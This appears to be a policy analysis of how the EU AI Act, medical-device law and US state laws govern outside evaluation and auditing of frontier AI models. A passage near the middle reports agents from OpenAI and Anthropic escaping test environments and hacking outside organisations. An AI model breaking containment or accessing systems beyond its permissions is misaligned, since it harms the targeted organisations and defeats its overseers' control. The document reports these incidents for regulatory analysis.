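Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of members must approve an alert, which has to give the developer's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then request information, evaluate the model or request measures, but it does not have to. It can also respond to an alert by placing the model in the systemic-risk category, which brings extra duties for the developer.

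An evaluator such as METR cannot issue an alert itself, but it can publish a finding that persuades the panel to issue one, or take the finding to the AI Office. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers (companies that build on someone else's model). None of these obliges the Commission to act, but the panel's alert at least gives an outside finding a formal route to the Commission.

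### The access decision

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical details. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

An evaluation that needs the developer's cooperation begins with a request for access. Article 92 requires the request to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusal. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, the regulation also requires the decision to specify the technical means, tools and components the developer must provide and the conditions for providing them. The decision may also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. These matter because a test of an AI agent can involve thousands of long runs, and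 a slow connection could ruin it.

The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may include:

- an application programming interface (API), through which an evaluator's software sends requests to the model;
- internal access, up to and beyond the levels that the developer's own employees have;
- the source code and the model's weights, or parameters;
- the computers that host the model;
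- the means to inspect and change the system's state while it is running.

If the Commission wanted to check SecureBio's DNA-screening result, it could ask for the railfree variant of Sol, which OpenAI has already made. It is less clear whether the Commission could order a developer to create a new variant. The regulation requires access to every element of the model that the evaluation needs and forbids constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, but it does not mention versions without safeguards.

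The Commission may also require the developer to disable any logging that could record the evaluators' activity, "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions in the logs and might adjust the model to them. But companies also use logs to detect theft and misuse, and the phrase "to the extent necessary" leaves open to dispute which logs must stay on.

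Unlike a notified body, the Commission can examine the trained model without first exhausting other reasonable means, so in principle its experts are in a stronger position.

### How the Commission selects independent experts

The Commission can do the testing with its own staff. If it wants outside experts, it normally publishes a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria. It can put suitable applicants on a standing list and later appoint experts from it without another selection procedure. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through its ordinary procurement process.

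Independent experts must meet the criteria in Article 68 of the Act. They must have expertise in AI, be independent of the providers of AI systems and general-purpose models, and be able to work carefully and objectively.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with others, and any earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the model's developer or any other provider over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. SecureBio tested Sol for OpenAI in 2026, so the Commission would have to consider any contract for that work if it wanted to appoint SecureBio to test Sol again that year.

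Such a contract would not automatically disqualify SecureBio. The regulation lists the ties the Commission is to consider, but does not specify how much weight each deserves or when a past tie becomes disqualifying. The words "at least" also allow the Commission to look back further than a year. The expert must stay independent throughout the appointment.

Each expert must make the same kind of declaration of interest as members of the scientific panel. According to a recital in the panel's own regulation, members' declarations should be public. The new regulation doesn't expressly require appointed experts' declarations to be published, so it's uncertain whether the public will see them.

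The Commission must also check an expert's information security before appointing them. An organisation that holds a frontier model's weights is an attractive target for thieves. The expert must keep sensitive information confidential and maintain adequate security throughout the appointment.

The developer has no veto over the choice. It may send the Commission reasoned observations if it believes an expert lacks the required competence or independence, and the regulation does not suspend the evaluation in the meantime. The Commission may end an appointment in three situations: a material change has cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, the expert has failed to protect confidential information, or the developer's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. This last standard is high enough to make it hard for a developer to remove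 a critical evaluator by complaining. (The provision refers to the wrong paragraph for these observations, apparently a drafting slip.)

### What follows a bad result

If the experts find that a model already on the market can carry out serious cyberattacks and has safeguards that are easy to defeat, the Commission has several options, each with its own conditions.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must have made a prima facie finding (an initial one that further investigation could overturn) that the developer has infringed the Act. An alarming test result is not enough for that finding unless the Commission can connect it to a breach, such as a failure to assess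 or reduce the risk as Article 55 requires.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. A worrying report from an outside evaluator such as METR or SecureBio may persuade the Commission to start an evaluation, but the Commission cannot base such a request on the report alone. If the developer offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

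The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 93 does not expressly tie this power to an earlier evaluation, although the Commission is unlikely to recall a major model without testing it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier mentioned a recall as an option for extreme cases when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

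The Commission can request information or evaluate a model without first opening proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence.

The developer receives every document that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. A small number of the developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, except for internal documents such as those of the Commission and the scientific panel. These specialists can therefore examine the methods behind any evaluator's report that the Commission relies on.

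Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. It can fine a developer that has intentionally or negligently broken the Act's rules, ignored a measure requested under Article 93, given false or incomplete answers to a request for information, or refused access for an evaluation. A developer that keeps the Commission's experts out therefore risks a fine even if its model is harmless. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

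The Commission has five years to impose the fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the day it ended. Each request for information or access restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time in court. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by decision, but it can reopen the case later if, for example, the developer's information proves misleading. The developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the EU.

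### What changed after the draft

The Commission published a draft of the regulation, dated 12 March 2026, and took comments until 9 April, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The final version is slightly less strict on developers in two places. The draft gave them at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, and the final version adds a week. The draft also allowed the Commission to make developers "disable and remove" logging measures, while the final text has only "disable".

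The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, wanted stricter rules. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), it welcomed the broad access powers, the control over logs and the interim measures, then made seven recommendations. The table splits the first, on independence and competence, into several parts.

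| Uuk's request | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Declarations of interest from appointed experts | Met in part: declarations are mandatory, but the regulation does not expressly require publication |
| Removal of experts who lose their independence | Met in part: the Commission may end the appointment but does not have to |
| Fixed exclusions for ties to developers, and a 12-month bar on joining one afterwards | Not met |
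| Explicit criteria for experts' technical skills | Not met: each call sets its own criteria |
| Interim measures that expressly cover models already on the market and remain available after proceedings open | Not met |
| Confidentiality for the identity of companies that complain | No explicit rule |
| Grounds and amounts for periodic penalties, which accumulate until a company complies | Not met, although the regulation mentions such penalties |
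| Published summaries of evaluations, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | Not met |
| Evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk | Not met |
| Access to versions with and without safeguards | Not explicit, though the general wording could cover both |

The Commission thus met the request on declarations, at least in substance, and left most of the others aside. Leaving out the request on complaints could deprive it of evidence. A company that builds its product on a frontier model may be among the first to notice a fault, but Uuk points out that if the developer learns who reported it, it could cut off the company's access or charge it more.

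Publication matters to evaluators as well as the public, because without a summary nobody outside the case can learn from the Commission's methods or check them. Uuk also based the request for longer evaluations on evaluators' experience that thoroughness depends on how long they have access. The final regulation sets a deadline for the developer to give access to its systems but no minimum period for the evaluation itself.

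### Medicines, food and the shortage of experts

Uuk compared the draft with two EU agencies' rules on expert independence. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. Its rules also cover consultancy and strategic advice, even without pay or a contract, and can cover lectures organised by a company. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) requires its experts to declare interests from the past five years, including investments, research funding and patents. Both agencies publish the declarations.

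By comparison, the AI regulation sets a short minimum period and defines ties narrowly. An evaluator could depend on a developer for free computing power or research grants without having a contract that clearly counts as a tie, although the Commission might treat these as shared resources. Outside experts who see the unredacted file on a developer's behalf must tell the Commission if they take a job with that developer, or with another company in the same markets, within three years after the investigation ends. The regulation sets no comparable rule for the independent experts who tested the model for the Commission. A tester who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason to be lenient, which is why Uuk proposed the 12-month bar.

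Copying the medicines rules is harder to justify, however, because medicine has a large supply of specialists in hospitals and universities, while far fewer people can evaluate a frontier model. Many of those people learned how at the companies that build these models or under contract to them. A strict three-year exclusion could leave the Commission with experts who have no conflicts of interest but little relevant experience. Uuk accepts this in the feedback, which describes experience at a developer as an asset and proposes that past ties should not count against anyone until 2 August 2028.

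After that date, Uuk would automatically exclude anyone who had a conflicting tie to any developer in the previous 12 months. For the two years before that, the Commission would consider only ties to the developer whose model it was evaluating. Current ties to any developer would disqualify an expert from the start.

For now, the final regulation gives the Commission much of the flexibility Uuk wanted, because the Commission can weigh experts' past ties case by case. But nothing in the regulation makes the test stricter when more experts become available. Uuk's fixed date would have put pressure on the EU to train and fund independent evaluators in the meantime. Without a fixed date, the Commission could cite the shortage of experts as a reason for leniency indefinitely.

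### Has the Commission used these powers yet?

By early December 2026, the Commission had used its power to request information. It had apparently not announced an Article 92 evaluation, a call for independent experts to carry one out, or proceedings that could lead to a fine.

The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler. They included questions about developers' general duties under the Act, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed this was the first use of the new powers.

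In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent its requests after finding that the documents both companies had voluntarily handed over were insufficient. Virkkunen told an audience in Dublin on 14 October that these requests covered "external evaluation", security and the monitoring of how models are used.

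The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, describes requests for information to both companies. The panel had contributed questions to these requests since a special meeting on 9 October. The Commission asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The word "investigating" may suggest more than has happened, since the document does not mention an alert from the panel or an evaluation.

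If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office will have a ground for evaluating the companies' compliance. But it may first have to settle whether the Act applies. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the summer's incidents happened during testing. Constantin cites lawyers who say this exemption puts testing outside the Act, but Stan reported in August that the Commission could evaluate models before release. The wording supports the lawyers' reading for a model that never goes on the market. It is less clear whether the exemption holds if a company later releases the model that escaped, or a closely related one. A narrow reading of the Act would keep the Commission's experts from evaluating models when their findings could do most to prevent harm.

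Staffing is another constraint. The evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing (Mätzler), but a unit of that size would probably need outside experts to examine several frontier models at once.

The AI Office is still working out how such experts could operate inside a company. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, issued on 27 November, invites specialists to an online workshop on "embedded evaluations" in January 2027. In these evaluations, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The Commission asks how long evaluators should stay, what they should be free to publish, and whether a regulator should grade them. Participants will advise the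 AI Office, but the call does not appoint them to evaluate models.

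## How do model evaluators and sector experts fit together when AI goes into a regulated product?

The notified body that assesses a medical device may know little about the general-purpose model inside it. Evaluators such as METR know these models well but have no part in approving devices. Both need clinicians to judge whether the device helps patients, because they can't tell that from the model's test scores.

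Suppose a company sells a triage tool to hospitals. A nurse in the emergency department enters a patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure, and the tool suggests how soon a doctor should see the patient and lists any warning signs. The company built the tool by adding its own instructions, medical guidelines and interface to a general-purpose model that it pays a large AI developer to use.

### One tool, two laws

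EU medical-device law covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose. It sorts devices into classes by risk, and from Class IIa upwards the manufacturer needs a notified body. The triage tool in the example is assumed to be in Class IIb, one step above IIa.

The official guidance on combining this law with the AI Act is MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers from June 2025. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), which is made up of member-state representatives, endorsed it together with the AI Board. The guidance isn't binding, and the Digital Omnibus has superseded its dates, but most of its explanations still hold.

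The triage tool is high-risk under the AI Act because medical-device law requires a notified body for it. MDCG uses emergency triage as an example. The AI Act also lists emergency triage among the sensitive uses in Annex III, for which providers normally assess their own systems. Where both routes apply, the medical-device route prevails, a rule the European Union has since written into the amended Article 43. The intended purpose the company declares therefore matters, because no notified body would examine the tool if the company could credibly present it as having no medical purpose. Under certain conditions, a hospital that developed the same tool only for its own use would not need a notified body either.

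Medical-device law requires evidence that the tool is safe and performs as intended. The AI Act adds rules on training data, logs, human oversight and fundamental rights, but it does not move the tool into a higher medical risk class or require a separate procedure. The company can keep one technical file and one quality management system for both laws.

Under the combined procedure, however, the notified body can issue a certificate for Class IIa and IIb devices without reading every device's technical file. In Class IIb it examines at least one representative device from each group of similar devices, and MDCG confirms that this sampling also applies to high-risk AI. If the company already makes several similar tools, the body might start with the file of one of those instead.

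MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' trade association, campaigned to move the AI requirements into medical-device law so that companies would not have to apply two laws in parallel. The legislators did not agree, and the association now hopes to continue the discussion during the revision of that law.

### What a model evaluation can contribute

A test of the underlying model can show the notified body which problems to check for in the product. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots' advice on respiratory problems with reference levels of urgency. In high-risk scenarios, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each model gave only 50 answers in these scenarios, so the exact rates are uncertain. But if the triage tool uses one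 of these models, the notified body has good reason to ask how the tool handles patients who are struggling to breathe.

An evaluation can also test robustness, meaning whether a model's answers stay stable when irrelevant details change. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists select changes to medical cases that should not have affected the advice, such as an extra item in the patient's history. Every model they tested did worse on the changed cases. An evaluator could do the same with triage notes by rewording them, adding spelling mistakes or mentioning an old knee injury.

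These results only partly carry over from the model to the finished tool. Wu and colleagues also tested clinical products that look up medical sources before answering, and these made fewer severe errors than general-purpose models. A prompt asking for complete recommendations improved the general-purpose models' results but worsened the clinical products' results. The triage company's instructions and guidelines could likewise remove some of the model's faults or introduce new ones, so someone has to repeat the important tests on the tool itself.

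No model evaluation can establish clinical benefit. MDCG expects the clinical evaluation to provide evidence that the device benefits the patients the manufacturer intends it for. For a triage tool, the benefit might be that seriously ill people see a doctor sooner without making others wait dangerously long. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, acknowledges that frontier models match or outperform clinicians on some reasoning tasks, but cautions that these results do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care. Most of the studies behind the results use simulated cases.

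A tool's value also depends on how people use it. Wu and colleagues asked 101 US generalist physicians to write treatment plans with or without AI assistance. Assistance improved the plans, but the physicians left out many of the AI's appropriate recommendations and still scored below the leading models working alone. If triage nurses also ignore good advice, a test of the model will overstate the benefit to the hospital.

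| Question about the triage tool | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the underlying model tend to miss certain emergencies? | Evaluations of the model |
| Does the advice change when a nurse rewords the same symptoms? | Robustness tests, repeated on the finished tool |
| Is the suggested urgency medically sound? | Cases written and judged by emergency clinicians |
| Do nurses notice its mistakes and accept its good advice? | A study of nurses using the tool |
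| Do seriously ill patients receive care sooner? | A clinical study in the intended patients |

### How information about the model reaches the notified body

The company must get much of this information from the model's developer. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build on it. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and information about its training data. It does not expressly include outside evaluators' results, so the AI Office may have an evaluator's report that the triage company has never seen.

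The company can ask for more under Article 25. The European Union's amended version requires the company and the developer to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the company needs to comply with the Act, but leaves the details to them. A careful company would ask for evaluation reports, known failures and advance notice of updates. It would also want permission to share confidential material with the notified body, because a contract like the one OpenAI has published can prevent an evaluator from sharing that material directly.

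A small company has little leverage over a large developer, and the notified body cannot do much to help because its inspection rights come from the company's application. If the developer withholds something essential, the body can refuse the certificate, but that hurts the company far more than the developer.

Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that downloads a free general-purpose model would still need an agreement with its developer, who may not know the company exists and has little reason to sign.

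The rules are more specific if the company turns someone else's finished AI system, such as a general chatbot, into a high-risk triage tool. The original system's provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, which it might be able to do with a sentence in the terms of use.

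### Who runs the tests, and who is responsible?

A notified body that knows more about medical devices than about language models can hire a specialist evaluator. Under Article 33, the body must ensure that the subcontractor meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies and must inform the notifying authority (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 33 AI Act Subsidiaries of notified bodies and subcontracting*). The triage company must also agree to the subcontracting, which gives it a veto that developers lack when the Commission appoints experts.

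An evaluator that works for the model's developer may struggle to meet the independence standard, particularly if the developer also sells a health chatbot that competes with the triage tool.

It's also unclear which tests the body can subcontract. Under Annex VII, the body must "itself directly" carry out any tests it needs beyond the company's own. A strict reading would rule out subcontracting these tests, even though they are where the body most needs a specialist. A looser reading would let an evaluator run them under the body's supervision while the body interprets the results.

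Whatever the arrangement, the notified body is fully responsible for its subcontractor's work. If the evaluator overlooks a serious weakness, the notifying authority will hold the notified body to account. The company remains responsible for the whole tool, including the behaviour of a model it cannot inspect. The developer has its own duties for the model under the Act and must provide what it promised in the written agreement. The hospital must monitor the tool in use and tell the company about problems where relevant.

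The company can also hire an evaluator directly and put the report in its technical file. This avoids the formalities of Article 33, but the notified body has to judge a test that the company commissioned.

### When the underlying model changes

The developer may replace its model several times while a hospital is using the triage tool. Unless the agreement fixes the model version, the tool's advice could change even if the company doesn't change its own software.

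Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. According to MDCG, a company can plan for changes by describing them in the technical file, along with the expected performance and how it will check each change. The notified body reviews the plan during the first assessment, and changes within the plan do not then require a new assessment under either law.

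MDCG discusses this option for systems that keep learning after they go on sale, which is different from replacing one model with another. The Act's definition seems broad enough to cover a planned replacement, but a notified body may doubt that anyone can predict how a model that does not exist yet will behave. A convincing plan would at least commit the company to rerunning its triage cases on each new version and set thresholds the version must meet before any nurse uses it.

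Alternatively, the agreement could require the developer to keep the approved version available for several years. The notified body would then know exactly what it had approved. But the hospital would keep that version's faults, and an urgent security fix might force a change anyway.

Tools that go on sale before the high-risk rules start on 2 August 2028 are exempt, but replacing a tool's underlying model after that date could well count as a significant design change and end its exemption. That would give the company a reason to keep an outdated model, even if a newer one missed fewer emergencies.

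### The notified bodies' warnings

Notified bodies doubt that they will be ready in time. After the political agreement on the Digital Omnibus in May 2026, their association Team-NB warned that designation could begin only once the EU and member states had adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years for authorities to designate the bodies and the bodies to assess devices. Team-NB complained that legislators had already let almost two years pass largely unused. It also expected late standards to make each assessment more complex, and predicted bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" for medical devices.

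Existing product assessors have interim powers only if authorities have already checked their staff's competence. BSI (2026), itself a notified body for medical devices, pointed out when this condition was in draft that authorities had checked whether such bodies could assess medical devices, not whether their staff understood AI-specific risks. Authorities could not have checked for the new competences because the AI Act had not yet introduced them. The final text keeps the condition.

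Few bodies will be able to use the interim arrangement if authorities apply the condition strictly, but if they apply it loosely, staff whose AI skills no authority has examined could approve the triage tool. BSI wanted authorities to treat the new designation as an extension of the old one and concentrate on AI skills, including the ability to assess datasets. This seems sensible because it would save time on paperwork while still checking the skills that matter most for patients.

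Specialists are also expensive. In its October 2025 *Contribution to the Call for Evidence*, the association Team-NB reported considerable increases in the cost of keeping staff qualified and questioned whether the qualification rules needed so much detail. It also asked for rules to let notified bodies recover the cost of extra work when manufacturers submit incomplete documents.

Team-NB's members would benefit commercially from lighter requirements and fuller payment, so these requests deserve more caution than the warning about the timetable. The association argues that notified bodies already certify devices containing AI. That experience is valuable, but, as BSI points out, no authority has checked their competence in AI. Subcontracting can't entirely replace AI staff either, because the notified body has to understand an evaluator's report well enough to take responsibility for it.

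### What sector experts do

An AI specialist can count how often the triage tool changes its advice, but a clinician has to judge which changes are dangerous. Someone must also decide how many unnecessary urgent referrals are acceptable to avoid one missed heart attack, because moving one patient up the queue delays others.

Sector experts therefore help define the harm before testing starts. Wu and colleagues built their test, NOHARM, around the harm patients could suffer if doctors treated an AI's recommendations as complete and followed them. That harm could come from bad advice or from leaving out something important. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, so a test for dangerous recommendations alone would have missed most of them.

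Experts also write the test items, or at least decide which ones are realistic. NOHARM draws on written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care sent to specialists. The researchers changed details to protect patients, and specialists then approved 100 cases across ten fields, including cardiology and dermatology. In 61% of cases, the specialists made minor changes to the recommendations or added missing information. They also chose the 1,000 variants for the robustness test. An AI evaluator without medical training could have produced the variants but could not have reliably judged which details were irrelevant.

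To prepare the scoring, the researchers had eight language models suggest good and bad actions for each case, then merged similar suggestions into 4,249 options. Three physicians rated each option on a nine-point scale without seeing one another's ratings. The panel had 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists.

An automated grader, also a language model, then compared each AI system's answers with these ratings. On a sample of 1,410 judgements, it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Such a grader saves scarce experts from reading every answer. But this one was strict, and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. A clinician should therefore review any answer that could decide whether a product passes.

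The main results cover 20 general-purpose and medical models and four clinical products, with automated testing in May and June 2026. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. The four clinical products had the lowest error rates. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any system tested.

That last comparison is a baseline, which experts need to interpret a score. A human baseline can change what the score means. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, uses questions about practical laboratory methods and troubleshooting that virologists developed and reviewed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), human experts answered 21.1% of the 107 text-only questions correctly. A score of 40% would fail an ordinary exam, but here it would be almost twice the experts' score. The report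 places Beam, the model it describes, among the highest-performing models on this test.

Finally, experts have to say what a result means for a particular use. NOHARM's cases are mostly low-urgency but puzzling outpatient problems, and Wu and colleagues caution that their error rates are not rates of harm in real clinics. A triage nurse sees unsorted patients and has only minutes to decide. The notified body would therefore learn little about the triage tool from even an excellent NOHARM score. The company would need emergency doctors and nurses to build a test based on their own work.

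### Disagreement, small pools and secret knowledge

Emergency clinicians may not agree on the right answers. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses assigned the same urgency level as physicians to only 53.1% of about 1,500 patients. ChatGPT 4o, now an old model, matched the physicians for 76.1%. The study treated the physicians' decisions as correct, so the result may show that the model was better at triage than the nurses, or only that its decisions were more like a physician's. Patients' later outcomes, such as unexpected transfers to intensive care, could help show which explanation is right.

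NOHARM's panel agreed more often. The three ratings fell within three adjacent points on the scale for 95.5% of the actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise moved it down a level. This guards against one alarmed rater inflating the results, but it can hide a danger that only the most specialised physician recognised. A notified body should ask for the split ratings as well as the final score. A pass mark of 95% agreement with one clinician makes little sense if experienced clinicians disagree about a tenth of the triage cases.

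A small pool of experts makes such disagreements harder to resolve. NOHARM needed 29 physicians for 100 cases, and medicine is a large profession. Most of its specialist raters practised in academic medical centres, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that local habits influenced the ratings. A European notified body would want clinicians who know the hospitals where nurses will use the triage tool. Conflicts of interest are also hard to avoid. NOHARM discloses consulting work for Google DeepMind by three co-authors, one of whom also consulted for Meta. In a narrower field, the same few people might write the questions, set the human baseline and advise the companies whose products they judge.

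Some tests of the underlying model need experts who cannot discuss their knowledge openly. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it can measure relevant knowledge but not whether a model could guide someone through an entire attack. The correct answers to some questions about nuclear weapons are classified, so only people with security clearance can write those questions and judge the answers. They usually do this within or alongside a government institute, and outside evaluators cannot check the test or its human baseline.

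The notified body does not need such a test to assess a triage tool, but the test's consequences may still affect the hospital. If the tool had relied on either of the models that Anthropic disabled in June 2026, it would have stopped working, however well it had performed in its medical assessment.

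## What do US laws and voluntary commitments require of outside auditors?

As of December 2026, no US law in force requires developers of frontier models to hire an outside auditor. Illinois will require one from 2028. California requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, and New York will do the same from January 2027, but neither state requires them to use any. Six large companies have promised the White House to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, but no authority can enforce the promise.

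None of these auditors would have a notified body's power to keep a product off the market. They report on companies, often after the models are in use. Their value to a regulator depends on what the audit covers and how much of the report officials can read.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, known as SB 315, on July 6, 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes on the bill of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. According to the Daily Herald, amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency, Anthropic and the advocacy group Secure AI. They clarified who may audit, what an audit should include and how developers can protect their secrets. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

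The audit requirement applies only to "large frontier developers". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, explains the two thresholds. The company must have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Together with its affiliates, it must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trained such a model but had less revenue would have to report serious incidents but would not need an auditor. The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

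Under the Illinois Act, the developer hires and pays the auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in such specialists. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the Act as also requiring the audit to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI does not yet have such standards, although company accounting does.

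The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. But the developer may impose security rules, such as forbidding the auditor to copy documents or take notes, or requiring the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The word "materials" fits documents better than a running model, so an auditor who wanted to test the model directly might have to persuade the developer that the audit required it.

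According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, describe each material deviation and the reasons for it, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The report must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.

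### Checking the company or testing the model?

The required contents of the Illinois audit report suggest that the auditor checks compliance rather than tests the model, although Crowell & Moring describes the audits as examining model risks and mitigations, which could imply testing.

From 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The Act specifies the topics the framework must cover, such as the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then apply, but the company writes the rules. Much of the audit therefore consists of checking whether the company followed its own rules.

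Suppose a framework promises that the company will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and will add safeguards if the model outperforms human experts on a virology test. The auditor would check whether staff ran the test before release, whether anyone compared the score with the threshold, and whether the person in charge could have delayed the launch, none of which requires the auditor to test the model.

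The company could follow its framework and receive a clean report even if it had set its threshold so high that no model was likely to reach it. A report might also list many deviations because a developer published its documents late, even though its model was harmless. A regulator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous still needs an evaluation like SecureBio's.

An audit can cover outside evaluations because the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If OpenAI promised outside biological testing in its framework, an Illinois auditor could check whether SecureBio received the promised access and whether anyone at OpenAI acted on its findings. Evaluators can't easily check this from outside because it requires the company's internal records.

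### What reaches the state

The auditor gives the report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also send a redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer must keep the full text for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

The officials who enforce the Act therefore read a version of the report that the audited company has edited. If a developer skipped a planned test of its model's hacking ability, it might argue that the details are a security risk and black out the passage showing how serious the omission was. The attorney general could presumably try to obtain the full report in a lawsuit, but would first have to suspect that the missing passage mattered.

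Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Violations, which include failing to have the audit done, carry fines of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, but no ban on release. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the largest first fine would be 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with up to 3% of turnover under the EU AI Act. Developers release new models more often than once a year, so many audit reports will concern models that are already on sale or out of date.

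Illinois will receive some information more often. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), large developers must normally send the state's emergency agency a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. METR's exercise with four companies in early 2026 examined the same kind of risk. But developers write the Illinois summaries themselves, and no outsider has to take part in the assessments.

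### California and New York

SB 315 borrows heavily from two earlier laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require large developers to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. Latham & Watkins point out that this requires companies to describe their own policies, not to have an audit.

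| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| Outside evaluators | Developer describes how it uses them | Developer describes how it uses them | Developer describes how it uses them |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
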